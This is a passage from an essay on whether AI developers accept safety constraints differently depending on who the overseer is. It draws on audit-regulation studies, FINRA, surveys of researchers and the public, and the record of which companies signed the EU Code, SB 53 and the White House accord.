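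The change seems to have improved audits, though less than its supporters hoped. Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* (2018) bases the conclusion in its title on research by Daniel Aobdia. The watchdog group POGO's *What the U.K. Can Learn from the U.S. Experience with Audit Reform* objects that inspectors still find large shares of the audits they examine defective. Both can be right, because the PCAOB tends to inspect risky audits, so its findings are a poor guide to the average audit. The 2002 law also limited the consulting work that auditors could sell to their clients and made executives vouch for their companies' accounts, so a simple comparison of audits before and after 2002 can't separate the effects of these reforms from the effect of the new inspector.

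Foreign auditors provide a better comparison. Some governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect firms on their territory, even those auditing companies listed in the United States. Phillip Lamoreaux reported in 2016 that auditors the PCAOB could inspect were more likely than those it could not to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. American standards applied to both groups, so the chance of inspection probably mattered, although the countries that blocked inspectors may have differed in other ways.

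Neither comparison shows whether auditors thought a public inspector had a right to judge them. *Public Oversight of Audit Firms* (Dowling, Knechel and Moroney, 2018) comes closer to that question, using the slippery slope framework to interpret interviews with audit partners and regulators in Australia. Partners thought the regulator had moved from collaboration towards coercion, and that this had kept trust from developing. Their firms responded by making compliance more visible, for example with more compulsory checklists. Some partners worried that these changes reduced the risk of a bad inspection without necessarily improving audits.

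The study relies on what partners said about audit quality, and they have an obvious interest in describing their inspector as heavy-handed. *Debate on Public Audit Oversight enforcement* (van Buuren and Wong, 2016), a commentary on an earlier version, emphasises how much auditors and regulators disagreed about how to improve audits. Still, the checklists are what the slippery slope framework would predict when power increases but trust does not. An AI developer in the same position might run every test an inspector could ask about and neglect a danger that isn't on any list.

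### A trial that changed who paid the auditor

Public companies in the United States still choose and pay their own auditors, although the 2002 law moved that task from managers to a committee of directors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when inspected companies lose this choice. The two-year trial, run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, covered 473 industrial plants, most of them textile factories.

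Under the existing rules, each plant hired a private auditor to measure its air and water pollution three times a year and report to the regulator. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant would cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors apparently saved money by not taking the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half the plants for a new system, which differed in four ways.

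1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not pick another.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the report said.
3. Engineers from independent colleges returned without warning to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

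Engineers also repeated measurements at some plants that still hired their own auditors, to check how honest auditors were under the old system. In that group, 29 percent of readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. Many of these were only just below it, where they would attract little attention. Auditors in the new system were 23 percentage points less likely to falsely report pollution below the limit, a fall of 80 percent.

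About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. The reductions came mostly from the dirtiest plants. That makes sense if plants feared punishment, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit.

Incentives explain these results much better than perceived legitimacy does. The regulator, the pollution limits and the penalties were the same for both groups. Some audit firms also worked under both systems at once (9 in the first year and 15 in the second), and these firms reported more truthfully when the plant was not paying them. The reward for lying differed between the two kinds of plant, while an auditor's belief in the regulator's right to rule would hardly have changed.

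Legitimacy could still have affected how the plants responded. Managers may have found a randomly assigned auditor fairer than one paid by the plant, but nobody measured their opinions. The four changes also came as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues have non-experimental evidence that the second-year bonuses improved accuracy further.

The trial also included a rough measure of acceptance, which was whether plants submitted reports. Plants in the new system could neither choose nor dismiss their auditors, but 70 percent of them submitted reports in each year, compared with 74 percent of the other plants in the first year and 64 percent in the second. Neither difference was significant. Submission was compulsory, so this does not mean that managers liked the arrangement, but it suggests that an overseer can take away a company's choice of auditor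 without driving the company out of the system. The auditors that AI companies agreed to hire in 2026 will be in much the same position as auditors under Gujarat's old system if each company picks and pays its own.

### How FINRA works

FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, is the model AI companies mention most, and it has much more power than an ordinary trade association. It took its present form in 2007, when the brokerage industry's main self-regulatory body merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. It is a private non-profit funded mainly by fees from the firms it oversees, and it receives no tax money.

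Almost every American firm that trades securities for the public must belong to FINRA. It writes rules, sets the exams that brokers must pass and inspects firms. It can fine, suspend or expel members, and an expelled firm loses most of its business. FINRA keeps the fines it collects, but its policy is not to spend them on staff pay. That policy should help its standing, since players in the experiment by Dickson and colleagues gave less help to enforcers who profited from penalties.

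The SEC supervises FINRA. FINRA has to submit its rules to the SEC, which can reject or change them, and a firm can appeal a FINRA penalty to the SEC and then to a federal court. People from outside the industry must outnumber industry members on FINRA's board.

Brokers therefore have good reason to obey FINRA even if they think it has no right to give them orders. Alpine Securities, a brokerage facing expulsion, argued in court that FINRA was a private body unlawfully exercising government power. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling the firm before the SEC could review the decision, but did not settle the firm's wider challenge.

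FINRA gets its money and much of its expertise from the industry, but its power over brokers comes from the law. A good compliance record among brokers would therefore be weak evidence that companies follow their peers' rules more willingly than a government's. Proposals for a "FINRA for AI" can keep the industry money and expertise but drop the legal power. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would do this, which would make it more like Responsible Care in that respect.

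### Accepted by members, distrusted by others

The features that make companies comfortable with an industry body often make other people suspicious of it. INPO keeps its plant reports confidential because it thinks staff would be less frank if outsiders could use what they said. That is probably true, and an AI engineer might likewise admit a near miss to a visiting colleague but not to a newspaper. But people who live near a reactor cannot read INPO's reports, so INPO's good opinion of the plant gives them little reason to feel safe, and they have to rely on the NRC instead.

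Outsiders' distrust also has a basis in experience. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, a presidential commission concluded that the offshore industry would not reduce its risks enough without effective government oversight (Oil Spill Commission, *Changing Business as Usual*). The commission also thought government could not do the job alone, and wanted chief executives to put pressure on one another. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, takes a similar position on AI in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (Wheeler, 2026).

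King and Lenox suggest giving "informed outsiders" the power to punish. These outsiders know enough to judge a company but gain nothing by favouring or harming it. An AI industry body would have as much trouble finding such people as an international inspectorate would. A retired engineer may still own shares in her former employer, and an academic may depend on a company for access to its models.

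Government control does not guarantee trust either. Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that any new federal AI agency would answer to the president, who could fire its head at will. He reports that AI executives say they want rules but fear the regulator. He recommends instead following the example of international accounting standards, which a club run by the profession began writing in 1973.

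The SEC refused to recognise the club's rules unless the club changed. In 2001 a new board took over. Its full-time members had to give up their ties to accounting firms, and their salaries came from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of public regulators gained a veto over appointments to the board, but not over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use those standards. Gadinis credits the board's independence for this, though the European Union's decision to make the standards compulsory for its listed companies from 2005 must have helped too.

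## What AI practitioners and the public say about who should oversee AI

Few researchers have asked AI practitioners which overseer they would accept, and the most detailed answers date from 2019. That autumn, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed people with papers at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 3,030 they contacted, 524 (17 percent) completed at least part of the survey. Each respondent rated how much they would trust each of five organisations, picked at random from a longer list, to shape advanced AI in the public's best interests, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal of trust).

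The researchers gave their highest trust ratings, above 2, to scientific associations and to intergovernmental research organisations such as CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The EU scored 1.98, the Partnership on AI (a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups) scored 1.89, and the UN scored 1.74. The US and Chinese governments both received low ratings. The researchers trusted the armed forces even less than the government of the country where they worked, and those in the United States gave the US military 0.73.

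The American public had nearly the opposite view. In *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2020) asked 2,000 adults similar questions in June 2018. Respondents gave the US military 1.56 and the UN 1.06. About 41 percent had at least a fair amount of confidence in "tech companies" to manage AI, compared with 26 percent for the federal government, which might regulate those companies.

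These ratings are weak evidence about legitimacy. Researchers judged whether an organisation would use its influence over AI well, assuming it already had a strong influence. Their answers measure trust in its motives and perhaps its competence, but not belief in its right to give orders. CERN, for example, does not inspect anyone, so a researcher could admire it as a place to do science without considering that it might delay the release of her model. Respondents also rated the EU years before it adopted its AI Act, when it had few rules for them to resent. Like the internists who preferred their own professional society's guidelines, they may have trusted scientific bodies most because these consist of people like themselves.

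The same survey included one question about a constraint on the respondents' own work. About 59 percent agreed that institutions doing machine learning research should seriously discuss a paper's ethical implications before publishing it. The overseer would be the researcher's employer or university. Respondents were not asked whether they would support the reviews more or less if a government agency ran them.

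Zhang and Dafoe also found no detectable link between Americans' support for developing AI and their trust in companies, international bodies or the US government, although earlier studies of genetically modified food and nanotechnology had found links between trust and support. Zhang and Dafoe had not planned this analysis in advance, and it bears only indirectly on constraints. Some people who trust the government may welcome AI because they expect officials to control it, while others may want officials to slow it down, and the two groups could cancel each other out.

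### What newer surveys add

No later survey appears to have asked AI researchers the same questions about trust, so nobody knows whether they still prefer international bodies. The largest recent survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), covers other subjects. It was emailed in the summer of 2024 to almost 100,000 people who had published AI papers, and the analysis used 4,260 responses. The response rate was only 7.6 percent, and 77 percent of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

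Two thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their effects on the world. Someone can agree with this without accepting an overseer. For example, an engineer who feels personally responsible for a model may conclude that she, rather than an inspector, should decide when it is safe.

Researchers also supported a limit that would bind their own field. Only about a quarter thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images. Among academics, 47 percent wanted companies to get creators' explicit permission, as did 43 percent of those in industry. The small gap suggests that people can support a constraint even when their employers would bear the cost. However, the question did not specify who would enforce it.

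When asked what worried them most about AI, only about 3 percent of these researchers named existential risk, the danger that AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction. Another 4 percent named alignment and control, and 4 percent named regulation, some because they wanted more of it and some because they feared it would be excessive or badly designed. Many safety constraints are meant to address risks that few of these researchers named as their main worry. Someone who thinks a required test guards against an imaginary danger may object to it no matter who enforces it.

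Surveys by the Pew Research Center suggest that distrust of governments has persisted. O'Donovan and colleagues note that Pew found that 1,013 AI experts and the US public both wanted more regulation. Yet neither group trusts the government or companies to regulate AI, according to Wiblin's 2025 interview with Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society. People can evidently want a constraint while doubting every plausible overseer. AI experts might therefore support the creation of a domestic agency but dispute its decisions from the start.

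### A request from 1,171 employees

These surveys mostly reached academics, but in July 2026, 1,171 people inside the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement warns that companies may soon automate AI research and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing that progress. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

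The request involves both a domestic government and an international effort, so signing it doesn't indicate which kind of overseer someone prefers. The signatories may have addressed the US government because they think it has the right to regulate them, or because it has the power to start negotiations. One signatory, a foreign national at Anthropic, commented that American support was essential for the rest of the world too. Another, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved.

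Self-interest could also explain much of the support. According to the statement, competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A rule binding all of them would remove that pressure, so an employee who wants such a rule may care mainly about whether the overseer can control her employer's rivals. Similarly, in the voting games with students, a shared decision seemed to help partly because it assured each player that the others would cooperate.

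The number of people eligible to sign is also unknown. If it was 20,000, about 6 percent signed, and if it was 5,000, about 23 percent did. Either way, we don't know what the rest thought. Some may have disagreed, some may have agreed but worried about their careers, and some may never have seen the statement. Seeing a chief executive's name on the list could have encouraged some of that company's staff to sign and made others feel they had to.

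More than a thousand employees, some of them very senior, publicly supported government involvement in the pace of their own work. A public signature is stronger evidence of commitment than an anonymous survey answer. But the signatories asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible, and did not promise to accept one. Some might have second thoughts when an inspector asks for their own training logs, as American officials did when they faced the prospect of Soviet inspectors entering American sites.

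### An experiment in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested the effect of a rule's source directly, though on the public. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 adults in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal had three features:

- its aim, which was either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation
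- who would develop the rules, either government authorities or technology firms
- its level, either national or international

A computer set the features at random, except that the two proposals in a pair were never identical. Each person judged nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. For each pair, they chose the proposal they preferred and rated both from 1 to 7. Social scientists call this a conjoint experiment. Because the features vary independently, researchers can estimate how much each affects people's choices.

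A proposal was 12.5 percentage points more likely to be chosen if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. Government rules were 2.9 points more likely to be chosen than rules by technology firms, and international rules had the same advantage over national ones. The aim therefore mattered about four times as much as either who wrote the rules or whether they were international. If the estimates are added up, a safety proposal with the less popular source, firms writing rules for a single country, would be chosen about 53 percent of the time, compared with about 47 percent for an innovation proposal with the more popular source, governments writing international rules.

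The ratings suggest that people did not feel strongly about the source. On the seven-point scale, government authorship added 0.07 points and an international level added 0.06. Even the least popular combination scored about 4.5, slightly above the midpoint. People who pick one overseer when forced to choose may still be quite willing to accept the other.

The results also differed greatly between countries, which the pooled figures don't show. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a proposal's chance of being chosen. Asterisks mark effects that were not statistically significant.

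| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
| China | +1.3* | +10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
| India | +3.0* | +1.6* | +5.4 |
| South Africa | +14.2 | −3.0* | +7.0 |
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| United States | +16.8 | +2.8 | +0.4* |

Chinese respondents strongly favoured government rules and preferred national rules to international ones, but had no clear preference between safety and innovation, so who made the rules mattered more to them than what the rules aimed to achieve. Americans showed no clear preference between national and international rules. Brazilians leaned slightly towards self-regulation by technology firms. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two leading AI powers may be less willing to share control, and that people may be more open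 to private alternatives where governments have less capacity to regulate complex technology.

The Chinese and American results matter most for frontier AI because the leading developers are concentrated in those two countries. An international overseer would therefore have the most to oversee in countries where the public does not prefer international oversight.

Preferences also depended on the problem. For AI in the workplace, people had no significant preference between government and firms, but for policing they favoured government by 4.6 points. International rules had their largest advantage, 5.0 points, in warfare, where one country's weapons threaten others. People seem to have chosen the body they thought suited the task, judging its competence and reach as much as its right to rule.

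People may have had no settled view about who should write the rules until they had thought about several examples during the survey. The preference for government over firms was 4.0 points stronger in the second block of questions than in the first, and 2.9 points stronger in the third than in the first, which implies that it was close to zero in the first block. The preference for safety did not change significantly from block to block.

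### Elites and experts

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 who had none of these. The elite's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker than the other group's, and their preference for government over firms was 8.6 points stronger. The two groups did not differ significantly on national versus international rules. People who could answer three factual questions about AI also had a stronger preference for government over firms.

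AI engineers might share these preferences, since they are usually well educated and well paid, but the elite comparison was exploratory and may partly reflect differences between countries. High incomes, as the survey classified them, were much more common among the Chinese and Indian respondents (35 and 48 percent) than among the American, British and German ones (about 13 percent). China and India also had the weakest preferences for safety, and China had the strongest preference for government. A comparison within each country would give a better idea of what elites think. Also, few of these managers and professionals are likely to have worked at AI companies, and an engineer has a personal stake in whether firms or governments write the rules.

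Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment comes closer than any opinion poll to isolating how much acceptance depends on who makes the rules. In a British YouGov poll, 61 percent supported stricter government regulation of how companies test AI, while 24 percent favoured self-regulation by the industry. That 37-point gap could partly reflect support for stricter rules, because the question offered them only from the government. When Lundgren and Tallberg varied the rule-maker separately from the aim, the British preference for government was only about 5 points.

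Respondents could still fill in details that the proposals left out, for example by expecting technology firms to write weak safety rules or governments never to agree on international ones. The proposals described who would develop the rules but did not mention inspectors or penalties. Respondents were also choosing limits for other people, so a voter who preferred international rules on AI in warfare would not have to open her own office to foreign inspectors.

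### Does trust in the government increase support for rules?

If perceived legitimacy makes people accept constraints, those who trust their government should be more likely to support AI regulation. Two studies seem to disagree on whether they are. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between confidence in the national government and agreement that AI requires regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), which used a 2023 survey of 1,099 US adults, found that people who trusted governments more were more likely to support slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems.

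Part of the disagreement comes from how Bullock and colleagues measured trust. Only one of the three questions in their index was about how much people trusted governments. The other two were about whether governments have the power to regulate AI development and to enforce the rules effectively, which the slippery slope framework classes as power rather than trust. Someone who thinks enforcement would fail has little reason to support a ban, even if they consider the government legitimate.

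When Bullock and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the question about trust, the link became much weaker, as the table shows. Each figure is the change in support, in standard deviations, when trust rises by one standard deviation and the other factors stay the same.

| Measure of trust in governments | Slowing AI | Banning some AI |
|---|---|---|
| Three-question index | 0.23 | 0.20 |
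| Index, after allowing for perceived risk | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust question only | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Trust question only, after allowing for perceived risk | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The sign of the weaker link also depends on what the analysis holds constant. Before any adjustment, people who trusted governments more were less supportive of slowing AI (a correlation of −0.28), because they also tended to trust AI companies and the technology itself and so saw less need for limits. The link becomes positive only when the analysis compares people with the same levels of trust in companies and AI. Lundgren and Tallberg made a similar adjustment for trust in technology firms, so this does not explain why the two studies differ.

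The two results are closer than they first appear. In the seven-country survey, people with high trust in their government scored 0.12 points higher on the seven-point support scale than those with low trust, with a margin of error from about −0.03 to 0.28. If the high-trust and low-trust groups were about two standard deviations apart, the 0.08 from the American study would correspond to a difference of roughly 0.26 points, which is within that range. Both studies are compatible with a small positive link, but neither supports a large one.

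The remaining gap may come from the different questions. Almost anyone can agree that AI "requires regulation", even people who picture a light code of conduct or an independent commission. Slowing or banning AI would take more intrusive state action, so trust in the state could matter more there. Combining countries may also blur the result. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) used data from 40,960 people in 24 countries and found that the link between trust in institutions and views on whether AI is good or bad for humanity varied with the social context. The paper describes two possible reasons. People who trust institutions may expect them to manage AI responsibly, while some who distrust institutions may welcome AI as a replacement for corrupt or incompetent officials. The data cannot show whether either happens.

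In the seven-country experiment, trust in government was more clearly associated with a preference for government rules over rules by firms. Trust may therefore affect whom people want as the overseer more than whether they want a constraint at all. In the American study, perceived risk was a much better predictor of support for limits, with a weight of about 0.5 for slowing AI and 0.6 for bans. An overseer might win more acceptance by showing people that a danger is real than by improving its reputation.

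### From preferring an overseer to obeying it

In a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 31 percent of researchers said they would resign, or threaten to, if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. In 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against a computer vision project for the US Department of Defense, and Google did not renew the contract. Practitioners' distrust of an institution can therefore influence what their company does. But refusing to help a military is different from quietly breaking a regulator's rule, and no survey of AI practitioners has examined whether the overseer they prefer is related to how they behave under one.

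Researchers could test whether engineers' preferences about who oversees AI are linked to their acceptance of safety constraints. They would first ask engineers about their preferences, then pay them to do a task in which different overseers issue the same guideline on writing up failed safety tests.

1. Each engineer rates a national agency, an international body and an industry association on their right to set testing rules and, separately, on their competence, strictness and ability to keep secrets. She also says which one she would prefer as an overseer.
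2. Several weeks later, a lottery decides which body's guideline she receives. All three bodies have agreed in advance to issue the same text, so the researchers do not have to lie about its source.
3. Each written account of a failed test takes ten minutes and earns no extra pay. The researchers have planted 20 faults in the models that she tests, ten in each half of the job.
4. The engineers learn that the overseer will audit the first half and deduct money for missing accounts, but will never see the records of the second half.
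5. The researchers count how many of the planted faults each engineer reports in each half.

The lottery would assign engineers with the same preferences to different overseers. Suppose engineers who got the body they preferred reported 70 percent of the faults in the unaudited half, and those who got another body reported 69 percent. We would then learn very little about obedience from polls about preferred overseers. We would learn much more from them if the second group reported 50 percent. The slippery slope framework predicts a wider gap between the two groups in the unaudited half than in the audited one.

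Comparing the two halves of each engineer's work also reduces the number of engineers needed, because it removes some of the variation between diligent and careless people. If the gap between an engineer's two reporting rates has a standard deviation of 35 points across engineers, the researchers would need about 190 engineers per overseer, or 570 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that the average gap differs by 10 points between two overseers.

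The ratings from the first step would help show whether legitimacy caused any difference between overseers. A stronger test would let half of the engineers under each overseer comment on a draft and receive a reasoned reply, without changing the text. If these engineers then reported more faults than the others, fair treatment would be the likely reason.

The experiment would measure individual engineers, but directors usually decide whether a company delays a release. Researchers could learn something about companies from the thousands of smaller firms that build products with AI. As in the Australian trial of tax letters, an agency could remind firms of an existing reporting duty and randomly vary whether the letter carried only the agency's name or also the name of an international body or industry association that endorsed the duty. Reporting rates would then show how whole companies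 responded to the added name, although complying would cost these firms far less than it would cost a leading developer to hold back its best model.

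## What AI companies accepted from different overseers

Since 2023, AI companies have faced at least six sets of safety constraints, from all three kinds of overseer. Most cover testing, security, or reports to someone outside the company, but the consequences for breaking them differ greatly.

| Instrument | Overseer | Main duties | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Domestic: the Biden administration, with no enforcing agency | Test models before release, protect model weights, help people recognise AI-made content | None of its own |
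| Seoul commitments, 2024 | International: Britain and South Korea as hosts, with no inspectorate | Publish a safety framework; hold back a model whose risks stay too high | None |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Regional: the European AI Office, part of the European Commission | Evaluate models, bring in outside evaluators, secure weights, report serious incidents | Fines under the EU's AI Act, up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
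| California's SB 53, in force since 2026 | Domestic: the state of California | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Domestic and industry mixed | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, a board committee | None |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), planned | Industry | Standards for testing and incident reports; certification of auditors | Not yet settled |

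Companies can choose whether to sign the EU Code, but they must comply with the AI Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that the Code describes steps a developer can take to comply with the Act, and that a company that declines to sign has to show compliance in some other way. SB 53 is a statute, so it applies without companies signing it. It covers developers that have used at least 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and has stricter duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

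| Company | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | EU Code | SB 53 | Accord 2026 | SAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed | Bound | Signed | Planning it |
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed | Bound; endorsed the bill | Signed | Planning it |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Signed | Bound | Signed | Planning it |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Signed | Bound if over the threshold | Attended, did not sign | No reported role |
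| Amazon | Signed | Signed | Signed | Bound if over the threshold | Attended, did not sign | No reported role |
| Meta | Signed | Signed | Refused | Bound if over the threshold | Signed | No reported role |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | Did not sign | Signed | Signed one chapter of three | Bound | Signed | No reported role |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Signed | Signed | Bound if over the threshold | Did not sign | No reported role |

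Six of the seven American companies signed at least part of the EU's Code, and five signed their own president's accord. A difference of one company means little, especially since only the Code is backed by a law. But the table doesn't support the idea that American developers will only accept constraints from Americans.

### Meta in Brussels and in Washington

In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced that the company would not sign the EU Code, saying it created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Fourteen months later Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, signed the White House accord, much of which he had apparently written. According to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), the idea came from a conversation with the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson. *Zuckerberg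 drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg then circulated a draft before the signing.

Kaplan's second reason resembles Franck's point about pedigree, since he said the Code demanded more than the legislators had authorised. But respect for Washington over Brussels does not seem to explain Meta's decisions, because Meta had also signed the Seoul commitments, which came from two foreign governments, and it has resisted domestic oversight. In August 2026 Zuckerberg objected to a proposed national AI regulator in a phone call with President Trump, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026). He did not ask Trump to drop the plan, but argued that the people appointed to run it should share Trump's light-touch approach, which is a concern about how strict an overseer will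 be.

The two texts differ enough in content to explain Meta's choice without appealing to legitimacy. The EU Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release and sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents. The accord is one page long, excluding signatures, and has no waiting period. The Associated Press story that NPR published as *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form, or had previously promised them, so Downs and colleagues would call the agreement shallow.

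Meta is particularly concerned about waiting periods. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy statements of five developers. In its statement, Meta rejects review before release and warns that delaying a model "even by a month" could cause the United States to lose its lead. It does not mention external audits there, so agreeing to hire an auditor under the accord was a concession.

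Enforcement also differs. Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $164 billion, so a fine of 3 percent would be about $4.9 billion, while breaking the accord carries no fine. But refusing the Code did not exempt Meta from the AI Act. Kodama and Chen quote Commission guidelines under which companies outside the Code may face more requests for information and for access to their models. Meta accepted that risk, perhaps to keep more freedom to argue about what the Act requires.

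Companies also faced political pressure. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported in October that industry leaders were preparing for a Congress controlled by Democrats, who then won both houses. The accord says its steps may eventually become law, and a company that drafts the voluntary version has a good chance of influencing the compulsory one. It is also harder to refuse a president in person, in his dining room, than to refuse the Commission in a press statement.

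Meta's future conduct will be hard to interpret because Zuckerberg wrote the accord. In the voting games, supporters of a rule followed it better when their group had chosen it. Meta may keep to the accord for the same reason, or because Zuckerberg wrote terms that Meta would find easy to keep.

### Microsoft and Amazon stay out

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the accord was agreed, but neither company signed it. Dislike of the overseer does not explain this well, because both companies had signed a pledge to the same president in March 2026. The White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) says they pledged that their new data centres would not raise household electricity prices. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*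 reports that Microsoft has also agreed to let a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assess early versions of its models before release.

Microsoft and Amazon also can't object to outside evaluation in principle, because both signed the EU Code, which requires it. They may have thought their partners' signatures covered most of what mattered, since Microsoft sells OpenAI's models and Amazon sells Anthropic's. This isn't fully convincing, because both also train their own models, and Nvidia signed although it mainly makes chips. The two companies' lawyers may have needed more time to examine a promise involving the board of directors, since Zuckerberg had come up with the idea only a week earlier. Or Nadella and Bezos may not have wanted to adopt a competitor's draft.

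Whatever the reason, Microsoft and Amazon gave the same White House two different answers within seven months. A theory that companies accept or reject overseers based only on who they are cannot explain the difference.

### One regulator, three chapters

The best evidence that content matters comes from xAI, which signed the EU Code's chapter on safety and security but refused the chapters on transparency and copyright. The company called parts of the rules "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". The Commission oversees all three chapters, and the AI Act's fines apply with or without a signature. xAI's view of the Commission's legitimacy could hardly differ from one chapter to the next, so it must have objected to what the two chapters required.

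Here the overseer stays the same while the rule changes, which is the reverse of the ideal test for a source effect, and only one company is involved. But together with Microsoft's and Amazon's two answers to the White House, this case suggests that a company's view of an overseer does not determine whether it signs.

Google accepted all three chapters of the Code despite its objections. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the Act and the Code "risk slowing Europe's development and deployment of AI". Tyler's theory predicts that someone who accepts a rule-maker's authority will follow even rules they consider mistaken, and Google's decision fits that prediction. Google may also have wanted the simplest way to prove that it complied with a law it could not avoid.

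The EU is a home regulator for Mistral, a French company. Mistral signed the Code in July 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also signed it in full. That July, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, was one of more than 40 European executives who asked the Commission to postpone parts of the AI Act for two years. Having a home regulator evidently did not make the law more welcome to Mistral. Mistral is the only European company in the table, so nobody can tell whether it signed more willingly than an American company would have.

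### What companies did after signing

Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) made the fullest check on any of these promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They used a detailed guide to score 16 companies on the oldest promises, the eight commitments of 2023, and counted only what each company had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 52 percent.

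Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The average score was 17 percent, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero and the other five averaging about 54 percent. The scores are based on what companies disclose, so they can't distinguish a company that does nothing from one that keeps its protections secret. Because a theft would hurt their own business, companies probably protect their weights better than the scores suggest but prefer not to explain how.

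The study therefore measures something close to compliance on paper. All 16 companies made their promises to the same overseer, so the scores can't show whether they would have kept them better under a different one. The study also has no comparison group of companies that did not sign. Some of the disclosures would surely have appeared anyway, because companies like to publicise their safety work.

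The only Seoul commitment with a deadline was to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. By March, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy, including every company in the table except Mistral, although xAI's was still a draft. That is a fairly good record for an agreement with no penalties or inspectors. However, several of these companies had published frameworks before Seoul, and companies give up much less by writing a document than by holding back a model.

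Disagreement began over what the promises covered. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its safety report only weeks later. In August, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them, and it had described the first version of the model as experimental. American officials once had a similar argument over what counted as a "component" of a missile defence system.

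In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required, according to Fortune. OpenAI answered that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. Like most EU governments in disputes with the Commission, OpenAI disputed what the rule meant but did not challenge California's right to make it.

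### Weak fines and a late start

SB 53 lets large developers set many of their own safety rules. Each developer writes a safety framework, and the state can fine it for departing from that framework. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government the power to check their claims. The drawback is that a company can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less.

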